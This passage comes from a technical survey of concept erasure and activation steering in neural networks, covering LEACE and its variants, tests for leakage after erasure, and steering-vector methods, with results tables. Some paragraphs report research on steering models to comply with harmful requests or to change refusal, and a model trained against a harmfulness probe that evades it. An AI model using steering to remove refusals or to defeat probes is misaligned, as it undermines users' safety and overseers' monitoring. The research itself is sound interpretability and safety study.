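|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
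| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

SAL did more damage to every model, and Belrose and colleagues conclude that using it alone would have overstated how much the models depend on parts of speech. Covariance may not explain the whole difference, because their version of SAL also lacked the correction that keeps the overall mean in place, which made it move activations further.

LEACE may also overestimate the dependence. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a baseline using only token frequencies, which suggests serious damage beyond the loss of grammar. Making the smallest change at each layer doesn't guarantee the smallest change in the final output, especially after dozens of edits in a row. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts.

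### Protecting a task

LEACE keeps the overall change small but doesn't account for which information matters for a particular task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces a method that does, called SPLINCE (SPLICE in an early version). If c is the covariance between the activations and a task label, SPLINCE finds the smallest edit that removes δ and leaves c unchanged. This is possible as long as c and δ aren't parallel.

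In the two-dimensional example, suppose the task label has equal covariance with both coordinates, so c points along (1, 1). LEACE would turn this direction into (0.5, 1). SPLINCE preserves it by turning (a, b) into (b, b), but this raises the mean squared change from LEACE's 2 to 3. The change grows quickly as the direction of c gets closer to that of δ. If c points along (4, 1), SPLINCE turns (a, b) into (4b, b), and the mean squared change is 51.

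Orthogonal removal, LEACE and SPLINCE leave (0, b), (b/2, b) and (b, b). Each result depends only on b, so a newly trained linear classifier can do equally well with any of them. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, linear classifiers retrained on their outputs without a penalty on large weights make identical predictions. There is no reason to estimate a covariance matrix when the classifier will be retrained this way. The choice of eraser matters when the classifier is trained with a penalty, or when it was trained beforehand and stays frozen, as the later layers of a language model do.

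Holstege and colleagues tested the frozen case by having Llama models continue sentences about people in various professions. They erased gender stereotypes, such as that plumbers are men, while trying to preserve factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". In the table, the first number in each pair is the factor by which one unit of stereotype multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", and the second is the same factor for factual gender. A factor of 1 means no effect.

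| Model | Before | SAL | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 / 15.71 | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.79 / 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 / 20.2 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.81 / 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 / 19.02 | 0.87 / 3.50 | 0.88 / 7.68 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three methods removed most of the stereotype's effect and slightly reversed it. LEACE kept much more of the effect of factual gender than SAL did. Both remove the same direction, so using the covariance clearly helped here. SPLINCE kept the most, but it strengthened the effect of factual gender by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and weakened it by about 30% in Llama 3. So preserving a covariance doesn't guarantee that a frozen network will use the information as before. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers, and they have no theory of when it should beat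 LEACE.

### When the concept and the task are associated

Some damage to a task is unavoidable when the task is correlated with the erased concept. He et al. studied detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays after erasing the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for collapsed lungs and 0 for the rest, whether or not there is a tube. It would then average 0.88 on images with a tube and 0.11 on images without. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so any linear score that still detects collapsed lungs must give different average scores to patients with the same lung status, depending on whether they have a tube.

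After LEACE, a linear probe's AUROC for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731, while a nonlinear probe's fell by only 0.021. SPLINCE didn't help. Retrained linear probes scored within 0.009 of their results with LEACE, as Holstege and colleagues' theorem predicts.

He and colleagues' solution is a variant of LEACE that erases less. It removes the difference between images with and without tubes within each diagnosis, but keeps the association between tubes and the diagnosis. The linear probe's AUROC then fell only to 0.865. Within a diagnosis, their strongest attacker detected tubes about as well as after ordinary LEACE (0.767 against 0.771). The variant needs labels for both the task and the concept, and it does not provide guardedness over the whole population. It suits cases where it is acceptable for the diagnosis to indicate treatment as it normally does. It made little difference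 for celebrity photographs, where most attributes were only weakly associated.

### When exact erasure deletes everything

Erasing a yes-or-no concept removes one dimension, but a concept can also be a long list of numbers, and erasing it can remove many more. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) examines what a medical model learned beyond the features that doctors use. One way to find out would be to erase the doctors' features from the model's activations and see what remains, but exact LEACE can leave nothing.

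Let C be the matrix of covariances between the activations and the features, and P the matrix that LEACE applies to the centred activations. Guardedness requires

PC = 0.

If C is invertible, multiplying both sides by its inverse gives P = 0. Every activation then becomes the overall mean, so no information survives.

Weak associations are enough. In Tello Ayala and colleagues' example, the activations have four independent coordinates, each correlated with one expert feature, and the correlations are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. A coordinate with a correlation of 0.3 shares only 9% of its variance with the expert feature, but LEACE deletes the whole coordinate. With real data, sampling error makes an estimated square matrix C almost always invertible, given enough examples, so LEACE would delete everything even if the features had nothing to do with the activations.

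Oracle LEACE avoids this when the features of each input are known, because it subtracts only what they predict. This leaves 91% of the variance in each weakly correlated coordinate and 51% in the one with a correlation of 0.7. Tello Ayala and colleagues instead whiten the activations and the features, find the directions in which the two correlate most, and remove only those whose correlation is above a threshold. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 removes the two strongly correlated coordinates and keeps the other two intact, but a linear probe can still partly predict the weakly correlated features from the activations.

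## Checking what an erased representation still reveals

Linear guardedness only covers linear probes, and only on the data that the eraser was fitted to. A nonlinear probe, a later layer or somebody who knows more about the examples may still be able to recover the concept. Testing an erasure therefore takes several probes, in roughly this order:

| Probe | What an AUROC near 0.5 shows | What may remain |
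|---|---|---|
| The original probe | This probe no longer works | The concept along another direction |
| A new linear probe, on new data | Little or no linear signal that the probe could find | Differences in covariance or shape |
| A new nonlinear probe | No signal that this kind of probe could learn from this much data | Subtler signals, or the concept at other tokens |
| New probes at later layers | No readable copy at those layers | Signals that those probes miss |
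| New probes within subgroups | No readable signal among otherwise similar examples | Leaks within subgroups that nobody tested |

The first four rows follow Fel and colleagues' proposed hierarchy for monitoring networks. Their fifth level uses a separate model to read the input or output, which can't show what the edited network represents. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the erasure failed, since reversing the probe's sign gives a working detector.

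### Old probes and new ones

Rerunning the original probe is a very weak test because it can reveal a coding error but not an incomplete erasure. In the two-dimensional example, LEACE turns every activation into (b/2, b), and the whitened probe (2, −1) scores all of these at zero. Projecting out the probe's own direction also makes its scores constant, but a new probe still reached 0.61 afterward.

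If the network keeps training, the old probe can fail while the concept stays easy to read. Fel and colleagues saw this when they trained Mistral 7B to be less harmful, using a loss computed from a harmfulness probe. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, but new linear probes at various layers scored 0.83–0.87. The same thing can happen to any network that trains after an edit, although this experiment didn't involve erasure.

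A new linear probe needs training data that was not used to fit the eraser. A logistic-regression probe trained on the eraser's own data gives every example the same score, even on a separate test set, so the erasure always passes. The test therefore needs three separate sets of examples: one to fit the eraser, one to train the new probe and one to measure the probe's AUROC.

New data can reveal a leak because the eraser removes an estimate of δ, not δ itself. Work in whitened coordinates and write the estimate as δ + ξ, where ξ is the sampling error. With n examples, a fraction π of them positive, each coordinate of ξ has a variance of about 1/(nπ(1 − π)). Projecting out δ + ξ leaves the part of δ that the estimate missed, which is −ξ with its component along the estimate removed. In d dimensions, the squared gap between the class means is therefore about

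(d − 1) / (nπ(1 − π)).

He and colleagues derive this and point out that the remaining gap doesn't depend on the size of δ, provided δ is large compared with the error. With 768 dimensions and 10,000 balanced examples, the gap is about 0.55 standard deviations, enough for an AUROC of 0.65. With 100,000 examples, the AUROC would be 0.55. A real probe will usually do worse, because it has to estimate the leftover direction from its own data. The results on the celebrity photographs are consistent with this estimate. The erasers had roughly 93,000 training images, and new linear probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.55.

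*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) studies a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The study set its criterion for a successful erasure in advance: a held-out linear probe must score no more than 0.02 above chance, or have an R² of at most 0.02 for a numerical concept. As a positive control, erasing the true class label must ruin the network's classifications. Without this control, an erasure that leaves the classifications intact might mean only that the edit never reached the part of the network that matters.

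### Equal means with unequal covariances

Suppose an activation has a single coordinate h, which is normally distributed with mean 0 in both classes but has variance 1 in the first class and 4 in the second. The means are equal, so δ is zero and LEACE has nothing to remove. A linear probe can only rank examples by h or −h, and both have an AUROC of 0.5. But large values of either sign are more common in the second class, so |h| ranks examples better than chance.

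To get its AUROC, write the two activations as Z₁ and 2Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The second has the larger absolute value whenever |Z₁/Z₂| < 2. The ratio of two such variables follows a Cauchy distribution, so this happens with probability

(2/π) arctan 2 ≈ 0.70,

where π is the usual constant. The leak grows quickly with more dimensions. Given ten independent coordinates like this one, the sum of their squares has an AUROC of 0.98, although every linear probe is still at chance.

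In the two-dimensional example, both classes were Gaussian with the same covariance, so after LEACE not even a nonlinear probe could tell them apart. If the second coordinate, b, instead has a variance of 4 among negatives and 16 among positives, LEACE still equalises the means but keeps b, and |b| separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.70.

Nonlinear probes still recover a lot about erased concepts from real representations. In He and colleagues' tests on celebrity photographs, nonlinear probes averaged 0.863 to 0.903 after LEACE, depending on the vision model, while linear probes averaged about 0.55. The vision models were frozen, so no training could have moved the concept into a form that LEACE misses.

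A nonlinear probe at chance doesn't prove that a concept has been erased, because the probe may have failed to learn. In a study of chest X-rays, He and colleagues used validation data to choose between logistic regression and a small neural network in each fold. With embeddings from DINOv2, an image model, this procedure detected chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.671, while the neural network alone reached 0.723. It's worth checking that the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, can find the concept before erasure.

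### The Waterbirds experiment

Fel and colleagues traced a leak of this kind through a network. They used Waterbirds again, with 2,066 training birds whose backgrounds always matched their type. They trained all of DINOv2's parameters to classify the birds while LEACE erased the background at layer 9. They then tested the network on 256 new birds, each shown on both backgrounds.

At layer 9, the original linear probe's score for the background fell to 0.44, and a refitted one scored 0.59. Nonlinear probes, both original and refitted, stayed above 0.98. Within two more layers, linear probes could read the background again. Testing only linear probes at layer 9 would have suggested that the erasure had mostly succeeded, although the network still had almost all the information needed to identify the background.

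LEACE had equalised the class means, but the covariances of the two classes were still oriented differently. A nonlinear classifier reached 0.842 even when restricted to the top two principal components.

The next layers can turn such a difference back into a difference in means. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a Gaussian input with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its average output is

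σ / √(2π),

or about 0.40σ. So in the one-dimensional example, the two classes have average outputs of 0.40 and 0.80 after a ReLU, and a linear probe has something to read.

This also works when every coordinate has the same variance in both classes and only the correlations differ. Suppose two coordinates a and b have variance 1, and their correlation is +0.6 in one class and −0.6 in the other. Then a + b has variance 3.2 in the first class and 0.8 in the second. A ReLU unit with this sum as input has a mean output of 0.71 for the first class and 0.36 for the second. Adding the output of a second ReLU unit with input −(a + b) gives |a + b|, which has an AUROC of 0.70.

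### How much of this is due to training?

Training strongly favored keeping information about the background in DINOv2, because the background perfectly predicted the type of bird in the training pictures. A frozen network wouldn't adapt to the eraser, so the Waterbirds result may overstate how much information about a concept LEACE leaves in a frozen network.

To study the effect of training, Fel and colleagues built a small ReLU network whose task involved one unwanted feature. They erased the feature partway through the network and refitted the eraser at regular intervals while training continued. The best possible accuracy was 0.806 with the feature and 0.652 without it:

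| Eraser refitted | Linear probe, R² | Accuracy just after a new erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Every 50 or 100 steps | 0.90–0.93 | About 0.50 |
| Every 10 steps or more often | At most 0.014 | 0.80 |

With slow refitting, the network rebuilt the feature along a new linear direction between erasures. That direction overlapped with useful features, so erasing it pushed accuracy below what the network could have reached without the unwanted feature. With frequent refitting, the network had no time to rebuild the linear code, so it used a nonlinear one, roughly the unwanted feature multiplied by a useful one, and lost almost no accuracy. A nonlinear probe could read this code with an R² of 0.99.

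Training strengthened the nonlinear code but didn't create it. In an untrained network, a nonlinear probe still recovered the feature after erasure with an R² of 0.94–0.95, because a ReLU layer that mixes two inputs automatically produces something like their product. Training at least tripled the code's share of the activations, and the next layer learned to decode it. All the refitting results come from one random seed.

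A network doesn't necessarily use a concept that a probe can read. When Fel and colleagues replaced the layers after the eraser with a linear output, a nonlinear probe still had an R² of 0.93, but the network's accuracy fell to 0.50 because the linear output couldn't use the remaining information.

When LEACE was applied at DINOv2's last layer, the gap between linear and nonlinear probes disappeared, and neither could recover the background. Probes placed just before the eraser both scored above 0.96, and the nonlinear probe was never more than 0.004 ahead. The background was still encoded linearly at that point, so LEACE could remove it.

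Fel and colleagues attribute this to the last layer feeding a linear output, so nothing in training favored a nonlinear code. That fits their small network, but they describe the trainable versions of DINOv2 as having a three-layer nonlinear output. The explanation may therefore be incomplete, and it would be risky to assume that linear erasure is safe at the last layer of every network.

### Leaks within subgroups

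A concept can be impossible to read across a whole dataset but still readable among examples that share a task label. He et al. call this conditional leakage. In their main example, a hypothetical hospital shares image embeddings so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment.

They used 19,237 X-rays, of which 3,196 showed a collapsed lung and 1,423 a tube. They kept each patient's images together when splitting the data, fitted the eraser on one part, trained the attackers on another and tested them on a third part. The attackers combined logistic regression with a small neural network.

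LEACE can create a linear leak here because it equalises the average scores of images with and without a tube, even though the share of collapsed lungs is 0.77 higher among images with a tube. If a linear score is still 1 higher for collapsed lungs, with or without a tube, then patients with a tube must score 0.77 lower than patients without one who have the same diagnosis. Somebody who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to guess who has a tube. A treated collapsed lung also scores only 0.23 higher than an untreated healthy one, which helps explain why LEACE hurt the linear diagnosis so much.

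Some inference is unavoidable. Guessing a tube whenever the lung has collapsed gives an AUROC of ½ + 0.77/2, or 0.886, without any embedding. So the relevant question is what the embedding adds to the diagnosis, which He and colleagues measure by comparing patients only with others who have the same diagnosis:

| Detecting a chest tube | Before erasure | LEACE | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
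| All patients, diagnosis not given | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the tube labels can still be predicted among patients with the same diagnosis, with a score of 0.771. This is well above chance. When He and colleagues shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis, 97.5% of results fell below 0.578. The overall score of 0.804 could be falsely reassuring, because it is lower than the score from predicting the labels using the diagnosis alone.

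Their repair, task-conditional LEACE, is the variant described earlier that erases information about tubes only within each diagnosis. It removes at most two directions, one per diagnosis. It is a single fixed map, so the hospital can apply it without knowing a new patient's diagnosis. This eraser would look worse than LEACE in the first row of the table, but only because it is designed to keep the link between tubes and collapsed lungs.

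The repair hardly reduced the leak among patients with the same diagnosis, partly because of sampling error. Only about 100 training images had a tube but no collapsed lung, so the eraser had a poor estimate of the difference in that group. To remove this problem, He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that they then attacked:

| Attacker and subgroup | LEACE | Proposed repair |
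|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, lung not collapsed | 0.564 | 0.502 |
| Logistic regression, lung collapsed | 0.530 | 0.483 |
| Neural network, same diagnosis | 0.740 | 0.655 |

The repair removed the linear leak, as intended. But that leak had been small, and most of the information the neural network recovered was nonlinear.

The results on celebrity photographs also suggest that nonlinear leakage is the larger problem. Across 85 pairs of attributes, attackers who knew the task label averaged 0.860 to 0.900 after LEACE, depending on the vision model. LEACE removed less than a tenth of the signal above chance. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated, and knowing the task label made little difference, so testing within subgroups matters mainly when the concept and the task are closely linked.

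### Erasers that also equalise covariances

If unequal covariances cause the leak, an eraser could equalise the class covariances as well as the means. Quirke and Belrose (2025) derive such an eraser, called quadratic LEACE, in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. They prove that once all classes have the same mean and covariance, no predictor built from the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products can beat a constant guess.

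Quadratic LEACE gives each class its own linear map and chooses the shared covariance that minimizes the average squared change. In the one-dimensional example with balanced classes, the shared standard deviation is 1.5, halfway between the classes' original values of 1 and 2. The eraser multiplies activations in the first class by 1.5 and those in the second by 0.75, for a mean squared change of 0.25. Both classes are then N(0, 2.25), so no probe can separate them.

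Like oracle LEACE, this eraser needs the label of every activation and can add information about that label. For example, pixel values lie between fixed limits, and stretching each class differently gives each class its own limits, which a flexible network can learn to recognise.

Quirke and Belrose found evidence of this when they trained image classifiers from scratch on erased pictures. Simple feedforward networks learned more slowly after quadratic LEACE. Two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, also did poorly at first on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. After about 16 epochs, their loss dropped sharply and ended up lower than that of networks trained on the original pictures.

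Using the same map for every class avoids adding information but destroys more of what was already there. In one dimension, if two classes have different variances, multiplying both classes by the same number equalises the variances only if that number is zero. With more dimensions, Quirke and Belrose first apply LEACE, then repeatedly project out the direction in which a class's covariance differs most from the average. This leaves some of the quadratic signal. It also visibly degrades pictures, as quadratic LEACE does, whereas ordinary LEACE barely changes how recognisable they are.

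Quirke and Belrose also tried adjusting the training pictures by gradient descent. The pictures stayed recognisable, but this method doesn't produce an eraser for new data. On some datasets, convolutional networks even learned faster after the repeated projections or the gradient descent than after LEACE. They conclude that known quadratic erasers are unreliable. Their experiments used pictures and newly trained networks, so the side effects of equalising covariances inside a frozen language model are still unknown.

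Classes with equal means and covariances can still differ in other ways. If one class is N(0, 1) and the other takes the values −1 and 1 with equal probability, both have mean 0 and variance 1, but a nonlinear probe can separate them perfectly.

### Removing every difference

Distributional erasure aims to make the whole distribution of activations the same in every class, so that no probe of any kind can recover the concept. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) do this with an autoencoder. An encoder turns each activation into a new vector, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the activation from that vector and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the vector doesn't need to contain it. Penalizing statistical dependence between the vector and the label trains the encoder to leave out information about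 the label.

They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the vector is fully independent of the concept, the vector keeps as much other information as possible. On the biographies used to test LEACE, their method gave a better trade-off between hiding gender and predicting professions than earlier nonlinear erasers. But training may not achieve either condition, so the vector still needs testing with new nonlinear probes. A frozen network's later layers also can't use the new vector directly, because it isn't in the original activation space.

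The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. This is clearly false for chest tubes and collapsed lungs. In simulations, Simai and colleagues found that small departures from this assumption did little harm. He and colleagues prove that when the association is strong, a representation fully independent of the concept must either lose the task information or leak the concept within at least one task class.

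Such a leak is possible even when the concept and the task are unrelated. Suppose each is an independent coin flip, and the erased activation records only whether the two match. The activation alone gives no information about the concept, but anyone who also knows the task label can work it out exactly.

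## Steering by adding a vector

Additive steering adds the same vector to a model's activations at one layer while the model generates text:

h → h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α its strength. The weights stay unchanged. Later layers then have to process the shifted activation, so the direction that detects a concept best isn't necessarily the best one to add.

### Choosing a vector, a layer and a strength

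The standard method is contrastive activation addition. It takes pairs of answers to the same question, one showing a behaviour and one not, and averages the differences between their activations. This average is equal to δ.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) applied the recipe to seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raj used one part of each behaviour's examples to compute a vector at every layer and another part to find the layer where the vector changed the behaviour most. Raj then varied the vector's strength at that layer, measured accuracy on three benchmarks of general ability, and chose the strength that gave the largest behavioural gain while keeping the accuracy loss within a set limit. Finally, Raj tested these settings, unchanged, on new examples. The best layers were 35–52% of the way through the Llama and Mistral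 models but 63–70% of the way through Qwen.

The change in behaviour carried over almost perfectly, with an average gain of 0.125 on the examples used for selection and 0.124 on new ones. (The gain is the change in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, or of the opposite answer when steering away from it.) Capability was less predictable:

| Allowed accuracy loss | Cases with a usable strength, of 56 | Cases that passed both held-out tests |
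|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

Raj counted a loss as within budget only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was also within budget, so some of the failures with a 1-point budget may be due to small samples rather than real damage.

The same α can have a small effect at one layer and a large effect at another, because activations differ in size. Raj therefore reports the length of the added vector relative to the typical length of an activation. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) instead multiplies α by the standard deviation of the activations along the steering direction. In the two-dimensional example, the standard deviation is 1.73 along δ and 1.26 along the whitened direction, so this rule gives the whitened direction a smaller step. When two directions are compared at the same α, a difference in their effects may therefore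 be due to different step sizes.

### Adding δ or adding the probe direction

Suppose the model's later layers detect the concept with the best linear probe, w = (2, −1), and we want to raise that probe's score by 4, the gap between the class means' scores. We can add either δ = (2, 0) or (1.6, −0.8), which points along w. The vector along w is shorter, but it also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect.

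Which shift is cheapest depends on how one measures the cost. Let the cost of a shift x be xᵀMx for some matrix M, and require wᵀx = c. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost, 2Mx, has to be a multiple of w, so

x ∝ M⁻¹w.

With ordinary length, M is the identity and the shortest shift is along w. Mahalanobis length measures how unusual a shift is for the data. It uses M = Σ⁻¹, so the shortest shift is along Σw. The best probe has the whitened direction w = Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the mean difference, which gives Σw = δ. Adding the mean difference is therefore the least unusual way to move that probe's score.

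A third option is M = Σ, which makes movement along high-variance directions expensive. All three shifts in this table raise the score by 4:

| Shift | Ordinary length | Squared Mahalanobis length | Cost with M = Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = (2, 0) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| Along w: (1.6, −0.8) | 1.79 | 4.16 | 2.56 |
| Along Σ⁻¹w: (1.54, −0.92) | 1.79 | 4.21 | 2.46 |

By Mahalanobis length, δ is slightly shorter than either alternative. With M = Σ, its measured size is more than three times that of either one. We can't choose between these measures by mathematics alone, because the right one depends on how later layers respond to unusual activations.

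A shift can also be typical of the data and still have side effects. If the model detects the concept from the first coordinate alone, then w = (1, 0), and the least unusual shift is along Σw = (2, 2). This shift has a squared Mahalanobis length of 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0), because the coordinates normally rise together. But it also raises the second coordinate and anything else that coordinate represents.

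Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue for a penalty close to M = Σ. Their method, COAST, fixes the activation's length and its cosine with a target direction, then looks for the activation with the smallest penalty that meets both conditions. M is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of activations h, without subtracting the mean. The idea is that features the model uses often or strongly contribute more to M, so disturbing them carries a larger penalty.

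They tested COAST by steering four models to comply with harmful requests while measuring accuracy on ordinary tasks. It kept up to 20% more accuracy than plain addition at the same rate of compliance. Spherical interpolation is a more informative comparison because it also fixes the length and the cosine but treats all directions equally. Averaged over steering strengths, its compliance rates differed from COAST's by at most 2.1 percentage points and its accuracies by at most 0.33. On Qwen, it did slightly better than COAST on both measures. Most of the benefit over plain addition therefore probably comes from fixing the length, not from using the covariance.

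Nguyen and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as the size of the shift, measured with M = Σ, increased. The correlation was stronger than −0.9 on all six tasks. But they varied the size by changing the steering strength, and almost any measure of a shift's size grows with strength, so the correlation doesn't show that M = Σ predicts damage better than ordinary length does.

### Experiments with both directions

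*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) gives a simple argument for steering with δ. If every pair of activations differs by exactly the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector, while a classifier's weights may only approximate its direction. The argument partly assumes its conclusion, since real pairs also differ in other ways.

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared directions on 29 grammar tasks. For example, "The author near the senators" should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators" with "are". They replaced the first sentence's activation along a chosen direction with the second sentence's, leaving everything else alone, and measured how far the log-odds moved towards the second sentence's verb. This is an exchange, not the addition of a fixed vector. The results for three sizes of the Pythia language model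 were:

| Direction | 14 million parameters | 410 million | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened, Σ⁻¹δ | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Mean difference, δ | 1.04 | 3.22 | 2.91 |
| Logistic-regression probe | 1.16 | 3.69 | 3.42 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The whitened direction did little better than a random one, even in the smallest model, which has only 128 dimensions. Poor estimation from the 400 training examples may therefore not be the full explanation, although it could have contributed in the largest model, which has 4,096 dimensions.

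The size of the edit may explain more. Exchanging activations along a direction moves them only by the part of their difference that lies along it, and there was no strength setting to compensate. If Σ⁻¹δ is nearly orthogonal to δ, the edit barely changes the activations. The same problem made Marks and Tegmark's comparison of truth directions harder to interpret.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, avoided this problem by tuning the strength separately for each method and concept. They used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 144 training examples each. For each concept, they steered two Gemma models at 14 strengths, chose the best strength on half the instructions and scored the method on the other half. Scores run from 0 to 2:

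| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference steered more than twice as well, so detection accuracy is a poor guide to steering. The mean difference still scored only 0.239 out of 2 for steering, and asking the model to include the concept worked far better.

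δ doesn't always steer better than a trained probe. Logistic regression beat it at every model size that Arora and colleagues tested. For image models, *SwordBench* (2026) reports that directions computed from simple statistics often steered better than trained classifiers on simpler datasets, even though they detected concepts less well. It also reports that trained classifiers did better on messier real images. None of these studies varied the covariance correction on its own while also tuning the steering strength, so they don't show how much of the difference between δ and a probe is due to covariance.

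### If the model's own readout is unknown

We usually don't know which weights later layers use to detect a concept, and what they detect may differ slightly from what the labels describe. In a 2023 post, EleutherAI argues that δ is the safest vector to add in this situation.

Let the model's unknown readout be βᵀh plus a constant. The only assumption is that this readout predicts the labels better than the best constant guess, under a convex loss that falls as the readout moves towards the correct label. Adding a vector u to h changes the readout by βᵀu, so u steers in the intended direction if βᵀu is positive.

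Any readout that satisfies the assumption has βᵀδ > 0. Suppose instead that βᵀδ ≤ 0, so that positives score no higher than negatives on average. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with its class average can't raise the expected loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't raise it either, since this never lowers the positives' score or raises the negatives' score. The result is a constant guess, so the original readout was no better than a constant guess.

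Conversely, any β with βᵀδ > 0 beats a constant guess when given a suitable scale and constant term. Positive multiples of δ are therefore the only vectors that raise every permissible readout. For any other u, there is a permissible readout that adding u lowers or leaves unchanged.

In the two-dimensional example, a step of length one has these effects on four possible readouts:

| Model's readout β | Its AUROC | Effect of a step along δ | Effect of a step along (2, −1) |
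|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 0.92 | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| (1, 0) | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| (1, 2) | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, 3) | 0.58 | 1.00 | −0.45 |

In this example, the whitened direction is slightly better if the model uses the best probe, and backfires if the model uses the readout (1, 3). But it backfires only for readouts with an AUROC below 0.61, so the danger that the theorem guards against doesn't arise here if the model detects the concept reasonably well.

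The guarantee is also weak, because it covers only the sign of the effect. A readout along (0.01, 1) has an AUROC of about 0.503, slightly better than guessing, and a unit step along δ changes the readout by only 0.01. Readouts even closer to chance would respond less, so the worst-case effect of δ can be arbitrarily close to zero. This is better than the negative worst case of other directions, but it doesn't mean that δ steers strongly. The argument also assumes that the readout is linear, but a large step may move the activation to a region where later layers respond quite differently.

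The theorem also implies that adding δ can push the model towards confounds in the training data as well as the intended concept. If most positive training examples are about cooking, for instance, a readout for cooking also predicts the labels better than chance, so adding δ will push the model towards cooking too.

### Filtering the mean difference

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, try to remove such confounds by comparing the target concept with several others. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, starts from the average of all the class means, μ_G. The unfiltered steering vector is the target's displacement from it,

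δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.

For each class c, they compute the scatter around the same centre, which combines the covariance within the class with the displacement of its mean:

S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ.

They then subtract the average scatter of the other classes from the target's:

A_t = S_t − r · (average S_c over the other classes).

The weight r sets how heavily to penalise variation in the other classes. The filter keeps the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues. These are the k directions, at right angles to one another, in which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted average of the others. If the columns of W are these eigenvectors, the steering vector is

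v = WWᵀδ_t.

This is an orthogonal projection, which keeps the part of δ_t inside the chosen subspace unchanged and removes the rest. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ would instead rescale every principal component without removing any.

Suppose the concept shifts activations by (2, 0), but an over-represented topic adds (0, 1), so δ_t = (2, 1). With the usual within-class covariance, the target's scatter is [[6, 4], [4, 5]]. Suppose the other classes' average scatter is [[3, 4], [4, 12]], because their topics vary more. With r = 1, A_t is [[3, 0], [0, −7]]. Keeping only the part of δ_t along the first eigenvector of A_t gives (2, 0), the concept's own shift. Whitening δ_t would give a multiple of (3, −1), which pushes the topic in the opposite direction.

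The method needs informative classes to compare. With only two classes that share a covariance matrix, both means are equally far from the centre, so the two scatter matrices are identical and A_t is zero at r = 1. Xenos and colleagues found that adding five to ten other concepts to a generic negative class helped markedly. On 20 concepts from AxBench, the score was 0.811 with ten extra concepts and 0.814 with twenty, then fell with fifty.

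To test whether the filter removes confounds, they deliberately introduced a topic confound into the training data for ten AxBench concepts. For each concept, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of the same size with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. The skew cut the unfiltered vector's score by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The filtered vector's score fell by 12% to 0.543, close to the 0.583 they got by deleting the known topic direction from the unfiltered vector. With skewed training data, the unfiltered vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so it mostly represented the topic. The filtered vector had a cosine of 0.071.

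This is good evidence that the filter can remove a confound without topic labels. It can do so only if the other classes vary along the confound more than the target does. A confound that occurs only with the target would look like part of the concept.

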